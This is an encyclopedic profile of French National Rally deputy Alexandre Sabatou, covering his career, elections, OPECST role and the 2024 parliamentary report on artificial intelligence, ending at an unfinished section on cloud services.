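# Alexandre Sabatou: career and work on artificial intelligence

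## Who is Alexandre Sabatou, and what did he do before entering parliament?

Alexandre Sabatou (born 18 February 1993) is a French politician in the Rassemblement National (National Rally, RN), the party Marine Le Pen led for years. He has represented the third constituency of the Oise, a department north of Paris, in the National Assembly since June 2022. Before that he managed computing projects for the French state. He is a vice-president of OPECST, the office that advises both houses of parliament on science and technology, and co-wrote its November 2024 report on artificial intelligence (AI).

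That report is the main reason to take an interest in his work on AI. He wrote it with members of other parties, on behalf of a parliamentary body rather than the RN. He has also argued about AI in his own name, as a member of the RN, which has a serious chance of winning the presidency in 2027.

### The Assembly, the RN and OPECST

The National Assembly is the lower house of the French parliament. Voters directly elect its 577 members, called deputies, one per constituency, in up to two rounds of voting. A term lasts five years unless the president dissolves the Assembly, as Emmanuel Macron did in June 2024. Local councillors cast most of the votes that elect the upper house, the Senate. Only the Assembly can vote a government out of office, and the government can give it the final say if the two houses cannot agree on an ordinary bill.

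The RN began in 1972 as the Front National, under Jean-Marie Le Pen, and took its present name in 2018. It is a far-right nationalist party that opposes immigration and much of what the European Union does. It holds 118 of the Assembly's seats, more than any other party. Jordan Bardella is its president. Marine Le Pen, who has led its deputies, is handing that post to Sébastien Chenu for the 2027 presidential election campaign, according to *Qui est Sébastien Chenu, qui va succéder à Marine Le Pen*, an article from LCP, parliament's television channel.

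OPECST, or the Office, is short for Office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques. A law of 8 July 1983 created it to inform parliament about the consequences of scientific and technological choices before parliament makes them. The Office does not pass laws itself. It has eighteen deputies and eighteen senators, and the political groups share the seats roughly in proportion to their strength, which is why RN deputies sit on it. For each inquiry, the Office appoints one or more of its members as rapporteurs. They question specialists, write a report and present it to their colleagues, who decide whether to adopt it.

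### Education

The Assemblée nationale's website gives Sabatou's birthplace as Nogent-sur-Marne, on the eastern edge of Paris, and lists his occupation as information systems project manager ("chef de projets SI"). His entry there doesn't include his schooling. According to online biographies, which are weaker evidence, he attended the Lycée Charlemagne, a state school in central Paris, and the École nationale supérieure des industries chimiques (ENSIC), an engineering school in Nancy.

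ENSIC, which dates from 1887 and is now part of the Université de Lorraine, teaches chemical and process engineering. Process engineers work out how to turn raw materials into a product on an industrial scale. They decide what goes into the reactor, at what temperature and pressure, and how to separate out the product, and they calculate how much energy the plant will need. The same methods are used for chemicals, fuels, medicines and water treatment. The course takes three years and leads to the title of engineer of the chemical industries, according to the school's 2026–27 brochure.

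Most French engineering students spend two years in preparatory classes after the baccalauréat, the school-leaving exam, and then three years at an engineering school. The Lycée Charlemagne offers both preparatory classes and ordinary secondary schooling, so Sabatou may have prepared for ENSIC there. On the usual timetable he would have graduated at about 23, his age when he started the first job he has declared, in January 2017.

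If the biographies are right, Sabatou trained as an engineer, not a computer scientist. This kind of engineering degree includes a lot of applied mathematics and some programming, which would have prepared him to follow a technical argument. He gained his experience of large computer systems in his jobs.

### Computing projects for the state

Sabatou declared two employers from before entering parliament, with the same job title at both. He listed them in the declaration of interests he signed on 30 July 2024, just after his re-election. Deputies must file one after each election with the HATVP, the authority that checks and publishes the declarations of French politicians and senior officials.

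| Period | Employer | Post |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 to October 2021 | AIFE, the state's financial computing agency | Information systems project manager |
| November 2021 to June 2022 | DGDDI, the customs administration | Information systems project manager |

AIFE (Agence pour l'informatique financière de l'État) comes under the ministry responsible for the budget. It runs Chorus, the software ministries use to commit spending, pay suppliers and keep the state's accounts. It also runs Chorus Pro, the portal through which firms invoice public bodies. Sabatou spent almost five years at the agency. His time there overlapped with the introduction of compulsory electronic invoicing for suppliers to the public sector, which was phased in between 2017 and 2020, starting with the largest firms and ending with the smallest. He may have worked on this, but he declared only his title, not the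 systems he was responsible for.

The DGDDI (Direction générale des douanes et droits indirects) is the French customs service, under the same group of economic and financial ministries. It collects import duties and taxes on goods such as alcohol and tobacco, inspects merchandise and pursues smugglers. Importers and exporters file their declarations electronically, so the service too depends on large computer systems. Sabatou worked there for about eight months, until he entered the Assembly. French law bars deputies from keeping most public-sector jobs.

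A project manager of this sort works with both the officials who will use a system and the people who build it. The manager establishes what the system must do, manages the schedule and suppliers, and sees the software through testing and into use. The job does not necessarily involve writing code, and neither of the two job titles suggests work on AI. It does give an inside view of how the state buys and runs its software.

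An English-language online biography, which cites a June 2022 local newspaper profile, gives a different account of Sabatou's career. In that account, he first worked as an "industrial and mining engineer" and then became an information systems manager at the central directorate of the border police in 2021.

His own declaration is the better evidence on whether he worked for the border police. He certified it on his honour, and a deputy who omits a substantial part of his interests risks a prison sentence. The dates also leave no gap, since he moved from AIFE to customs between October and November 2021. The border police are a separate service under the interior ministry. Most probably someone confused the two, because customs officers also work at the borders and check travellers' passports at some smaller crossings.

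The mining engineer is a more unusual case. French civil servants belong to a corps, which has its own rules for recruitment and promotion, and they remain members when they change posts. A decree of 29 April 1988 created the corps of *ingénieurs de l'industrie et des mines* (literally "engineers of industry and mines"). The economy ministry recruits some of them through a competition open to outside candidates and based on their qualifications, as in the Ministère de l'Économie's *Arrêté du 29 avril 2026* (2026). According to a recruitment leaflet from DREETS Normandie, the state's regional directorate for the economy and labour, these engineers work mainly for that ministry.

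This fits Sabatou well. He reportedly had an engineering degree, and both of his employers belonged to that family of ministries. If he was a member of the corps, "industrial and mining engineer" is a mistranslation of his civil-service status, which he would have held while managing computing projects. There was little time for an earlier career in industry or mining between his graduation and January 2017. His membership is still an inference, because he declared his posts without naming a corps. Settling the question would require an official appointment order.

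### From Debout la France to L'Avenir français

While working at AIFE, Sabatou also rose in Debout la France ("France Arise"), a small party that Nicolas Dupont-Aignan founded in 2008 after breaking with the Union for a Popular Movement, the main party of the French right. Debout la France claims the legacy of Charles de Gaulle and is sovereigntist, meaning that it wants to take powers back from the European Union. In 2018, when the party claimed 22,000 members, Sabatou became head of its youth wing. Alexandre Loubet, who had run the youth wing until 2017, later took the same path into parliament.

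The two men left Debout la France in the same wave of departures. On 22 November 2020 Jean-Philippe Tanguy, a vice-president of the party, announced that he was leaving, and about sixty of its officials followed him. They disagreed with Dupont-Aignan's strategy for the 2021 regional elections and wanted to support Marine Le Pen in the 2022 presidential election. They first called themselves Demain la France, then formally launched their movement as L'Avenir français ("the French Future") in March 2021, with Le Pen present.

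L'Avenir français is allied with the RN but has its own organisation, and the two overlap. Loubet joined the RN and became its communications director. Thomas Ménagé, another founder, worked with the party without joining it. According to biographical accounts, Sabatou joined the RN as early as 2020 and also belonged to L'Avenir français. In the regional elections of June 2021, the movement won fourteen seats across eight regions. A year later, five of its members, including Sabatou, entered the National Assembly, where they sit in the RN group. All five kept their seats in 2024.

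L'Avenir Français adopted its *Motion de soutien à la candidature de Jordan Bardella* (2023) at its first congress, in Paris on 7 October 2023. In it, members call themselves a Gaullist party and argue for a "Europe of nations". They voted unanimously to back Bardella and the RN in the European elections of June 2024, which they saw as a chance to punish Macron at mid-term and a step towards winning the presidency in 2027. Tanguy signed as national coordinator and Loubet, who was also running the RN's European campaign, as secretary-general. The members of the national committee signed only collectively, so the motion does not show Sabatou's rank in the movement.

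His one documented post there dates from September 2023, the month before the congress. In his declaration to the HATVP, he listed L'Avenir français's financing association among the bodies he helped to direct, and he marked the role as one he was keeping. French parties must collect donations through an intermediary, either a named person or an association of this kind, so that the authorities can check where the money comes from. Sabatou did not specify whether he was the association's chair, its treasurer or something else.

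The Assemblée nationale records Sabatou as attached to the larger party, the RN, for public funding. Part of the state's funding for parties depends on how many members of parliament attach themselves to each one. The former members of Debout la France have done well inside the RN. Tanguy came first when RN members elected a new national council in October 2026, according to LCP's *Jean-Philippe Tanguy au plus haut, Mathieu Valet consacré*.

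## How was he elected, and what posts has he held?

Sabatou won his seat, which Macron's party had held, by 1,297 votes in June 2022 and kept it two years later by 1,659. Both times his opponent in the second round came from La France insoumise (LFI, "France Unbowed"), the radical-left party that Jean-Luc Mélenchon founded.

### The third constituency of the Oise

The constituency lies on the southern edge of the Oise and includes the town of Creil. A nature park separates it from the built-up area around Paris. Its four cantons, the districts France uses for departmental elections, are Creil-Sud, Méru, Montataire and Neuilly-en-Thelle. It had about 74,500 registered voters in 2024. Sabatou's local office is in Chambly, according to the Assemblée nationale. His substitute, who would take over the seat if he died or joined the government, is Jonathan Verbeken.

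For most of the past forty years the constituency has had a Socialist deputy. Jean Anciant won it in 1988 and lost it to the Gaullist right in 1993. Another Socialist, Michel Françaix, held it from 1997 until 2017, when he finished fourth. Pascal Bois, of the party Macron had founded the year before, won the second round with 57.68% of the vote against Philippe Murer of the Front National.

Murer lost, but his party's share of the first-round vote rose from 18.89% in 2012 to 21.59% in 2017, before Sabatou had any part in its campaigns. Sabatou's own party at the time, Debout la France, got 689 votes there in 2017, or 2.26%, so he would have been very unlikely to win the seat as its candidate.

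### A first candidacy around Méru

According to online biographies, Sabatou stood for the RN in Méru in the regional elections of June 2021. But candidates in regional elections don't stand for a single town, because each party puts forward a list for the whole region, with a section for each department. Departmental elections took place on the same two Sundays, and in these each canton elects a man and a woman as a pair. Sabatou may have stood in the departmental election in the canton of Méru, or he may have been on the Oise section of the regional list and campaigned around the town. The biographies don't mention him winning a seat. The candidacy connected him with one of the constituency's four cantons a year before he ran for parliament.

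### The elections of 2022 and 2024

To win a seat in the first round, a candidate needs more than half of the valid votes and the support of at least a quarter of registered voters. If no one achieves this, the top two candidates advance to a second round, along with any others supported by at least 12.5% of registered voters. The candidate with the most votes in that round wins.

| Round | Sabatou (RN) | LFI candidate | Pascal Bois (Macron's camp) |
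|---|---|---|---|
| First, 12 June 2022 | 9,031 (30.14%) | Valérie Labatut: 7,885 (26.31%) | 6,415 (21.41%) |
| Second, 19 June 2022 | 14,066 (52.42%) | Valérie Labatut: 12,769 (47.58%) | Eliminated |
| First, 30 June 2024 | 19,487 (43.10%) | Amadou Ka: 14,149 (31.29%) | 8,556 (18.92%) |
| Second, 7 July 2024 | 21,940 (51.96%) | Amadou Ka: 20,281 (48.04%) | Eliminated |

One online table gives Labatut 8,900 votes in the first round of 2022, but 7,885 is the figure that fits both her percentage and the total number of valid votes.

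In 2022 only about 41% of registered voters took part in each round. Bois, the sitting deputy, came third and was eliminated. Labatut represented an alliance of left-wing parties, so supporters of the centre and the traditional right were left with a choice between the radical left and the far right. They seem to have split almost evenly. Sabatou gained 5,035 votes between the rounds and Labatut gained 4,884, so Sabatou's lead barely changed. The totals can't show how individuals voted, since some people voted in only one round or cast a blank ballot.

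The victory was part of a national breakthrough for the RN, which went from eight deputies in 2017 to 89. Sabatou's term began on 22 June 2022. In his declaration to the HATVP, he listed his employer for the next two years as "peuple français" (the French people).

The June 2024 dissolution cut that term short by three years. Macron announced it on the evening of 9 June, just after the RN came first in France in the European elections. Sabatou had three weeks to campaign before the first round.

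The number of valid votes in the first round rose by half, from 29,967 in 2022 to 45,218, and Sabatou more than doubled his own total. Bois stood again and won over 2,000 more votes than in 2022, but he fell 756 short of the 9,312 he needed to reach the 12.5% threshold, so only two candidates qualified for the second round. In many other constituencies, a third candidate qualified and then withdrew to avoid splitting the vote against the RN.

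Sabatou led the first round by 5,338 votes and won that second round by 1,659. He added 2,453 votes between the rounds, while Ka, the candidate of a new left-wing alliance, added 6,132. One reason is probably that Sabatou had fewer voters left to win over than in 2022, when the conservative Republicans and Reconquête, Éric Zemmour's far-right party, took 4,284 first-round votes between them. In 2024 the only other far-right candidate took 573, and the Republicans had no candidate. The other likely reason is that left and centre parties urged voters across the country to keep the RN out.

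His majority therefore grew in votes but shrank as a share of the total, from 4.8 percentage points to 3.9. The seat is still marginal, because he would have lost it if 830 of his voters had switched to Ka.

### Posts in parliament and at the Council of Europe

| Post | Known dates |
|---|---|
| Member of the Assembly's finance committee | On the committee on 2 July 2022 |
| Member of OPECST | From July 2022; in the new parliament, by 3 October 2024 |
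| Vice-president of OPECST | From 3 October 2024; still in post in April 2026 |
| Substitute member of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe | 29 November 2024 to 25 January 2026 |
| Alternate on that assembly's migration committee | 29 November 2024 to 25 January 2026 |

Each deputy sits on one of the Assembly's eight standing committees, which examine bills before the full house debates them. Sabatou began his first term on the finance committee, which deals with the state's budget and taxes. This was a reasonable fit, since he had worked for the agency that runs the state's accounting software. It is not certain how long he stayed on the committee.

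The Sénat's *Composition de la délégation française à l’Assemblée parlementaire du Conseil de l’Europe* (2024) lists Sabatou as a substitute in the French delegation to the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly. The delegation had 36 deputies and senators, six of them from the RN. Substitutes stand in for absent full members. National parliaments send some of their members to the assembly, which debates and adopts recommendations to governments and elects the judges of the European Court of Human Rights. The Council of Europe, based in Strasbourg, has 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. It is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights.

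Sabatou was the alternate for Pierre Meurin, another RN deputy, on the migration committee, according to his entry on PACE's website, *Mr Alexandre Sabatou*. The committee dealt with migration, refugees and displaced persons, and in December 2025 it also took on economic co-operation. He sat first with the European Conservatives Group and Democratic Alliance, and from 3 February 2025 with the European Conservatives, Patriots & Affiliates.

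### How he became a vice-president of OPECST

Sabatou joined the Office within a month of entering parliament. On 19 July 2022, Senator Gérard Longuet chaired its first meeting after the election and welcomed him as a new member, according to the minutes (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 1*, 2022). Three of the Office's eighteen deputies were from the RN: Sabatou, Aurélien Lopez-Liguori and Jean-Philippe Tanguy, his former colleague in Debout la France. At 29, Sabatou was one of the two youngest members present at the meeting, so custom required him to help with any secret ballot.

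A bureau of eight runs the Office. It consists of a president, a first vice-president and six other vice-presidents, three from each house. The president and first vice-president must come from different houses, and the presidency alternates between deputies and senators every three years, according to a brochure by OPECST (2023). Members vote on each post separately. A candidate needs an absolute majority to win in the first two rounds, but only the most votes in the third. By custom, only deputies vote for the deputies' posts when the Assembly has just been renewed.

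A vice-president's influence is mainly in planning the Office's work. In July 2022, for example, the new president, Pierre Henriet, called a bureau meeting to settle the autumn programme. In October 2023, the next president, the senator Stéphane Piednoir, planned to ask the bureau to have the rapporteurs finish their final report on the side effects of Covid-19 vaccines by the end of the year. An ordinary vice-president is one of eight people who make such decisions, and has no special control over a report's conclusions.

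No fixed quota gives each political group a vice-presidency. At the July 2022 meeting Catherine Procaccia, a long-serving senator, reminded her colleagues that the three deputies they chose as vice-presidents could not all come from the same political camp, and Henriet agreed. Six deputies stood for the three posts. Tanguy, the RN candidate, came last with three votes, the same as the number of RN deputies in the room. He had complained that his group, the largest in opposition, held no vice-presidency on any standing committee. He withdrew after the first round and left the room while the others finished voting. The posts went to a Republican, a member of Macron's party and a Socialist.

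The same three kept their posts unopposed on 24 October 2023. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 181* (2023) lists no RN deputy as present or excused at that meeting. Piednoir told members there that the Office normally gives each inquiry to a deputy and a senator, one from the majority and the other from the opposition. Opposition members could therefore expect a share of the reports even without a seat on the bureau, and Sabatou became a rapporteur on AI before he became a vice-president.

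The 2024 dissolution reopened the deputies' posts. On 3 October 2024 Sabatou stood for first vice-president against Henriet, who came from Macron's camp, and the Socialist Gérard Leseul. In the first round Leseul received six votes, Henriet and Sabatou four each, and a fourth deputy one, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 194* (2024). Sabatou did not stand in the second round, which Henriet won by ten votes to six.

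Leseul received the same number of votes in both rounds, while Henriet gained six. Only one more deputy voted in the second round than in the first, so Sabatou's supporters very probably gave Henriet his majority. The ballot was secret, but four RN deputies attended the meeting, and Sabatou had received four votes in the first round.

He became an ordinary vice-president a few minutes later. Three deputies, Sabatou, Leseul and Jean-Luc Fugit, stood for three posts, and Piednoir declared them elected without a vote. The RN does not seem to have attracted more support from other groups than in 2022, but this time no other group put up a rival candidate, and the RN was now the largest group in the Assembly.

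Sabatou was still a vice-president in April 2026, but the bureau came up for renewal again that autumn, and it is unconfirmed whether he kept the post. The presidency changes hands after each partial election of the Senate, and the Sénat (2026) had set the latest one for 27 September. It was a deputy's turn to preside. When the presidency last changed, in 2023, members filled all the vice-presidencies at the same meeting, so Sabatou's post was probably open too.

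## How did he come to work on AI, and what was his part in the 2024 report?

Sabatou became a rapporteur on AI in October 2023, after the leaders of both houses of parliament asked OPECST to study the subject. He was initially one of four authors, and was the only deputy to sign the report. When OPECST met to adopt it in November 2024, he presented the part on governance and regulation and all 18 recommendations.

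### The request and the choice of rapporteurs

To mark OPECST's fortieth anniversary, celebrated in July 2023, the governing bureaus of the Assembly and the Senate jointly asked it to report on new developments in AI. The presidents of the two houses, Yaël Braun-Pivet and Gérard Larcher, proposed the idea. Piednoir, the Office's president, told members at the adoption meeting that such joint requests are rare (OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 198* (2024)).

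The Office had published its first report on AI in March 2017. Later that year, researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and in November 2022 OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The new rapporteurs had to explain what had changed since that first report.

On 26 October 2023 the Office appointed Sabatou alongside Huguette Tiegna, a deputy from Macron's party; Patrick Chaize, a Republican senator; and Corinne Narassiguin, a Socialist senator. The group had two deputies and two senators, two women and two men, from four political camps. *ChatGPT, et après ?* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024) describes this balance but doesn't explain how the Office chose each person.

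The balance helps explain why the RN had a place, but not why Sabatou got it instead of Tanguy or Lopez-Liguori. His years managing computing projects for the state are a plausible reason, but neither he nor the Office seems to have explained the choice.

### Hearings and trips

In France, the rapporteurs questioned officials, researchers and companies, including Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI, the best-known French developer of language models. They also heard from Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian researcher who led the first international scientific report on AI safety. They made four trips in early 2024.

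| Dates | Place | Some of the people and bodies they met |
|---|---|---|
| 21–23 February | United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute, Google DeepMind, a member of the House of Lords |
| 14–21 April | New York, Washington and San Francisco | Members of Congress, the White House science office, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia |
| 24–25 April | Brussels | European Commission, European Parliament staff |
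| 25–26 April | Netherlands | Europol, ministries, universities, an alliance of AI firms and researchers |

The published list of meetings doesn't show which rapporteurs went on each trip. Sabatou later described what "we" had seen in San Francisco and the Netherlands, so he very probably went to both. He told the Office that in San Francisco they had met graduates of leading French schools who had moved to the United States looking for fewer restrictions. He admired the Dutch system because researchers could spend three to five years in a company, earn more, and then return to a university.

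He also took part in a public hearing on 26 March 2024 with Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who co-chaired the government's AI Commission. They recommended that the state invest €5 billion a year in AI for five years. Sabatou asked them how to encourage long-term private investment in French firms, and whether €25 billion would be enough to counter the American technology giants. He also asked whether some matters, such as data management, should stay purely French, according to OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 188* (2024).

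The June 2024 dissolution interrupted the inquiry. Tiegna lost her seat in July, and only sitting members of parliament may present or sign a report. If Sabatou had lost his too, the Office would have had to find another deputy or publish a report signed only by senators.

### What he presented on 28 November 2024

The three remaining rapporteurs each presented one part of the report. Chaize explained the technology, from the history of AI to the stages needed to supply it, known as the value chain. Narassiguin covered its political, economic and cultural effects, including American dominance, disinformation, jobs and copyright. Sabatou presented governance and regulation. All three signed the whole text, so this division doesn't prove who drafted which part.

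He began with France's own strategy. A plan launched under President François Hollande in January 2017 was soon abandoned. In March 2018 Macron announced a new €1.5 billion strategy meant to make France a world leader in AI. It paid for research institutes, university posts and supercomputers.

Sabatou compared two supercomputers to show how far France had fallen behind. Jean Zay, a public supercomputer opened in 2019, ran at 36.85 petaflops, or 36.85 million billion calculations a second. An extension planned for the end of 2024 was to raise this to 125.9 petaflops. Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI had built to develop its Grok models, ran at 3,400 petaflops. On these figures, Colossus was 27 times as powerful as the enlarged Jean Zay.

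The gap was wider still in Nvidia's H100 chips, then the leading processors for AI. Colossus had 100,000 of them, and xAI expected to double that number within months. Jean Zay was to have 1,456, a ratio of 69 to one. This ratio probably differs so much from the petaflop ratio because the petaflop figures were measured in different ways. They imply about 34 teraflops (thousandths of a petaflop) per chip for Colossus but about 61 for each chip added to Jean Zay. The number of chips is therefore the safer comparison, and it strengthens Sabatou's case. Many research teams also have to share Jean Zay, while only one company uses Colossus.

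His other criticism was that nobody was really in charge of the strategy. The state's national coordinator for AI had a small team inside the economy ministry and no real authority over the strategy. The post had changed hands often and had repeatedly been vacant. In April 2023, the Cour des comptes, France's public audit court, had found the strategy's results insufficient.

Piednoir had opened the meeting by reminding members that the Office was no place for party politics. Sabatou nevertheless told them that the strategy drifted with the president's announcements and "communication plan". The report's summary puts this more mildly, referring to announcements by the executive and to AI events. The criticism was not unique to the RN, since a Republican and a Socialist had also signed it.

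He then turned to the strategies of 17 other countries, which the rapporteurs had compared with France's. Six were in the European Union and eleven elsewhere, including the United States, China, Israel and Brazil. The rapporteurs used several as models for their recommendations. Sabatou described the EU's rules as complex and unfavourable to innovation. The AI Act sets duties according to the risk of each use of AI and the power of the underlying models.

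The rapporteurs had also found about ten projects for governing AI worldwide, run by bodies such as the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe. Sabatou told the Office that this was too many.

### The recommendations for the Paris summit

Five of the 18 recommendations concerned the international AI summit that France was to host on 10 and 11 February 2025. The rapporteurs wanted participants to:

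- treat AI as a broad subject and give up an approach "exclusively" focused on risks, with education and digital sovereignty added to the programme
- put world governance of AI under a single organisation, the UN
- begin work on regulation that covers every stage of AI, from the data to the final use
- launch a European research and industry programme with at least France, Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain
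- give a deputy and a senator seats on the summit's steering committee.

The UN proposal was the most ambitious. Sabatou and his colleagues wanted a new specialised agency whose tasks would range from coordinating regulation to narrowing the digital divide between rich and poor countries. They argued that only the UN had full legitimacy to do this.

When Piednoir asked if the idea was realistic, Narassiguin conceded that no binding rules would emerge soon, because the interests of China and the United States conflicted. She saw talks at the UN as compatible with European regulation. Sabatou favoured the proposal because he thought regulating too early handicapped French companies and that the EU was not necessarily the right level for regulation. Their agreement on the UN therefore left open how much the EU should regulate in the meantime.

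### The recommendations for France

The other 13 recommendations were for a national AI policy. Sabatou considered the most important to be the one for a self-reliant French or European industry across the whole value chain. He argued that France need not try to match the United States or China, because a good AI at home was better than a very good one belonging to its neighbours.

The rapporteurs cited McKinsey figures showing that European companies had less than 5% of the market in chip design, chip manufacturing, cloud computing and supercomputers. Europe led only in machines that etch chips, thanks to the Dutch company ASML. The recommendation had no cost or timetable, so it is better read as a direction than as a plan. The words "French or European" also hid a disagreement, since Sabatou wanted France to do as much as possible itself and Narassiguin preferred to work at European level.

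To fix the lack of leadership, the rapporteurs proposed clear objectives, regular evaluation and a coordinator who would answer to the prime minister. They also wanted to abandon Macron's "start-up nation" policy, which they considered elitist, and set up regional centres modelled on a Dutch alliance of companies, universities and public bodies.

They used Finland as their model for training and called for AI courses for schoolchildren, students, workers and the general public. They also recommended regular studies of how AI was affecting jobs and inequality, and wanted employers, unions and the state to hold national talks about the changes.

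The argument for public research was that private laboratories had gone far ahead. Jean Ponce, a French computer scientist, later told the Office that this was wrong for robotics and computer vision, though he agreed that universities struggled to afford the computing power for large language models. The rapporteurs wanted public money to support a wider range of methods than the Transformer, including symbolic AI, which reasons with logical rules, and world models, which learn how the physical world behaves.

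They also asked the government to revive Confiance.ai, a programme in which researchers and industrial companies developed tools to make AI reliable enough for fields such as energy, transport and defence. It had ended in 2024 and had cost the state about €3.75 million a year. The rapporteurs put this at 1% of the €37 billion they said the AI Commission had proposed, but it was about 0.01%. Elsewhere in the report, they gave the Commission's figure as €27 billion.

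Copyright reform was meant to protect people whose works companies used to train models, and to settle the status of works made with AI. The rapporteurs suggested debating a system of payments like the one that requires online platforms to pay newspapers for using their articles. They also raised the possibility of making a company that had collected data illegally remove the data's influence from a finished model, a technique called machine unlearning.

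They also proposed keeping control of French cultural archives, such as those of the national library, and building French-language datasets for training AI. They took the idea from Spain and suggested including regional languages such as Breton and Corsican. They objected to experts from American or Chinese companies representing European countries on technical standards.

The last recommendation was to have OPECST itself monitor the government's AI policy. An inquiry by the Assembly's law committee had proposed the same thing in February 2024. One of the inquiry's two rapporteurs, Stéphane Rambaud, was also an RN deputy.

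Not all of this can be read as Sabatou's personal programme. National sovereignty is a favourite theme of the RN, but the passage on European cooperation also includes a warning against leaving AI to "capitalist" and oppressive uses, which is closer to the language of the left.

### Salmon's objection and the vote

Just before the vote, the Green senator Daniel Salmon objected to the first recommendation. He thought that giving up an approach "exclusively" focused on risks might suggest that the Office wanted to hide them. He had already argued that AI threatened human diversity and mental health, and that societies could set limits on a technology, as they had with genetics. He said he would vote for the report anyway.

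Piednoir replied that the rapporteurs wanted to include AI's benefits in everyday life without neglecting its real risks. He considered the report balanced.

The full text mostly supports Piednoir. The rapporteurs discuss disinformation, cyberattacks and bias at length, and say that AI already posed real and certain risks. But Salmon's worry was reasonable when it came to the most extreme dangers. The rapporteurs thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) unlikely for the time being, and did not want the summit to spend too much time on whether AI could threaten humanity's survival. They also recommended promoting the "rather optimistic" outlook of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Bengio, whom they had also heard, was much more worried.

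The Office adopted the report unanimously, but only ten of its 36 members attended (seven senators and three deputies). Three of them had written the report, and Sabatou was the only RN member present. The vote shows that members of rival parties could accept the text, but it does not show that every group on the Office endorsed it.

### What came of the recommendations

The Paris summit took a broader approach than its predecessors in Britain and South Korea. About 60 countries signed a declaration that covered jobs, the environment and access to AI as well as safety, though the United States and Britain refused. The broader approach matched the first recommendation, but the rapporteurs can't take much credit because the organisers had chosen the summit's five themes before the Office adopted the report.

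The summit's signatories backed two UN projects agreed in September 2024, a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments, instead of creating a single world organisation for AI. The UN General Assembly set up both in August 2025, but neither is the specialised agency that the rapporteurs wanted. The main European announcement in Paris was InvestAI, an EU plan to raise €200 billion, rather than a programme among the five countries the rapporteurs had named.

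It is unclear whether any deputy or senator joined the steering committee. According to the Assemblée nationale, its foreign affairs committee did hear from the president's special envoy for the summit the week before it opened, and later questioned a member of the government about the results.

Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of mostly private investment in AI in France. Much of the money was to come from foreign investors, including the United Arab Emirates. That could help close the gap in computing power, but it falls far short of the independence Sabatou had called for. Copyright reform was still under discussion in April 2026, when the Senate's culture committee was examining the use of creative works to train models. For most of the other national recommendations, there is no clear sign that the government acted because of the report.

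The best-documented follow-up was OPECST's own hearing on 2 April 2026 to update the report, where Sabatou and Narassiguin led the discussion (OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 222* (2026)). The two were due to present their conclusions on 30 April (OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 223* (2026)). They had recommended this kind of monitoring, although the Office had decided on the hearing alone and a single hearing is not permanent oversight. Piednoir acknowledged at the hearing that some AI developments were arriving faster than the Office had imagined.

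## What does he argue about AI in his own name?

Sabatou's most consistent argument is that France should build as much of its own AI as it can. He made this argument in 2024 while answering colleagues at OPECST, where he disagreed with Narassiguin, and he has repeated it in written questions to ministers. His views on regulation and the pace of AI progress are less settled.

### How much France should build by itself

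Sabatou told OPECST on 28 November 2024 that France should do as much as possible at home, for obvious reasons of national sovereignty. He argued that France was not a small country, since it had invented the TGV high-speed train and been among the first to have very good nuclear power stations. If France were starting on nuclear power in 2024, he said, people would probably say that it couldn't manage alone. He did not rule out European cooperation, and cited the aircraft maker Airbus as proof that it could work.

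Narassiguin wanted sovereignty on a European scale, with France as strong as possible within it. She was impressed that the Dutch had realised they lacked the resources to compete with OpenAI or Nvidia and had concentrated on niches where they could compete. She thought the Americans were too far ahead to catch in some areas, and that specialised systems, in health for example, would use much less energy than a rival to ChatGPT. She rejected the idea of an "Airbus of AI" because the technology was changing too quickly.

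Sabatou's examples show that France can complete large technical projects when the state backs them for decades, but they are weaker evidence that it can do so alone. France gave up its own reactor design in 1969, and Framatome built most of today's nuclear fleet on designs licensed from the American company Westinghouse. The first Airbus, the A300, flew with American engines. Both industries bought essential technology abroad, so they succeeded without being independent at every stage.

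The state railway and the state electricity company were also guaranteed buyers for trains and reactors, whereas users of a French chatbot can switch to an American one the same day. AI companies don't have as long as Airbus, which delivered its first aircraft in 1974 and did not overtake Boeing's annual deliveries until 2003. Sabatou himself told OPECST on 30 April 2026 that firms adopting AI have to update their technology after three months.

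He also mentioned Dailymotion, a French video site that he thought might still be a major company if France had protected it. The government did intervene in 2013 to stop Yahoo from buying a majority of the site, but Dailymotion still fell far behind YouTube. Sabatou's call for more spending on supercomputers is a better answer to that problem than protection.

The best evidence for his position came later. On 12 July 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, suspended foreign nationals' access to two of its models on the orders of the US authorities, according to *Dépendances numériques*, a Theatrum Belli article about an Assembly inquiry. That month a deputy from the centre-right party Horizons asked the government which sovereign systems France could rely on if a foreign power cut off access again, according to Assemblée nationale records. A weaker French model is worth more if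 France can lose access to the best foreign ones overnight. But a European model would offer the same protection, so the episode doesn't settle the argument with Narassiguin.

### Mistral AI and household savings

Sabatou told OPECST in 2024 that Mistral AI was the best option for requests in French, though he did not consider it a leader. He argued that a language carries a culture and a way of thinking, and that a model's data brings these into its answers. Narassiguin also wanted to support the company but pointed out that it had slipped in recent international rankings.

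Sabatou worried that foreign investors were taking a larger share of Mistral with each funding round and might eventually control it. He therefore favoured a sovereign fund for new technologies that could draw on household savings, as the Livret A does. The Livret A is a tax-free, state-guaranteed savings account that most French people hold and can withdraw from at any time. A public financial institution lends much of the money for social housing.

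Such a fund could give French companies a large source of domestic money. But many start-ups fail, whereas social housing brings in steady rents, so someone would have to cover the losses for savers to keep their guarantee. Sabatou did not specify who would cover these losses, how large the fund would be, or how he would treat investors from elsewhere in Europe. In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder, which fits the 2024 report's aim of a "French or European" industry but not a strict preference for French ownership.

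### Cloud services, the civil service and his party

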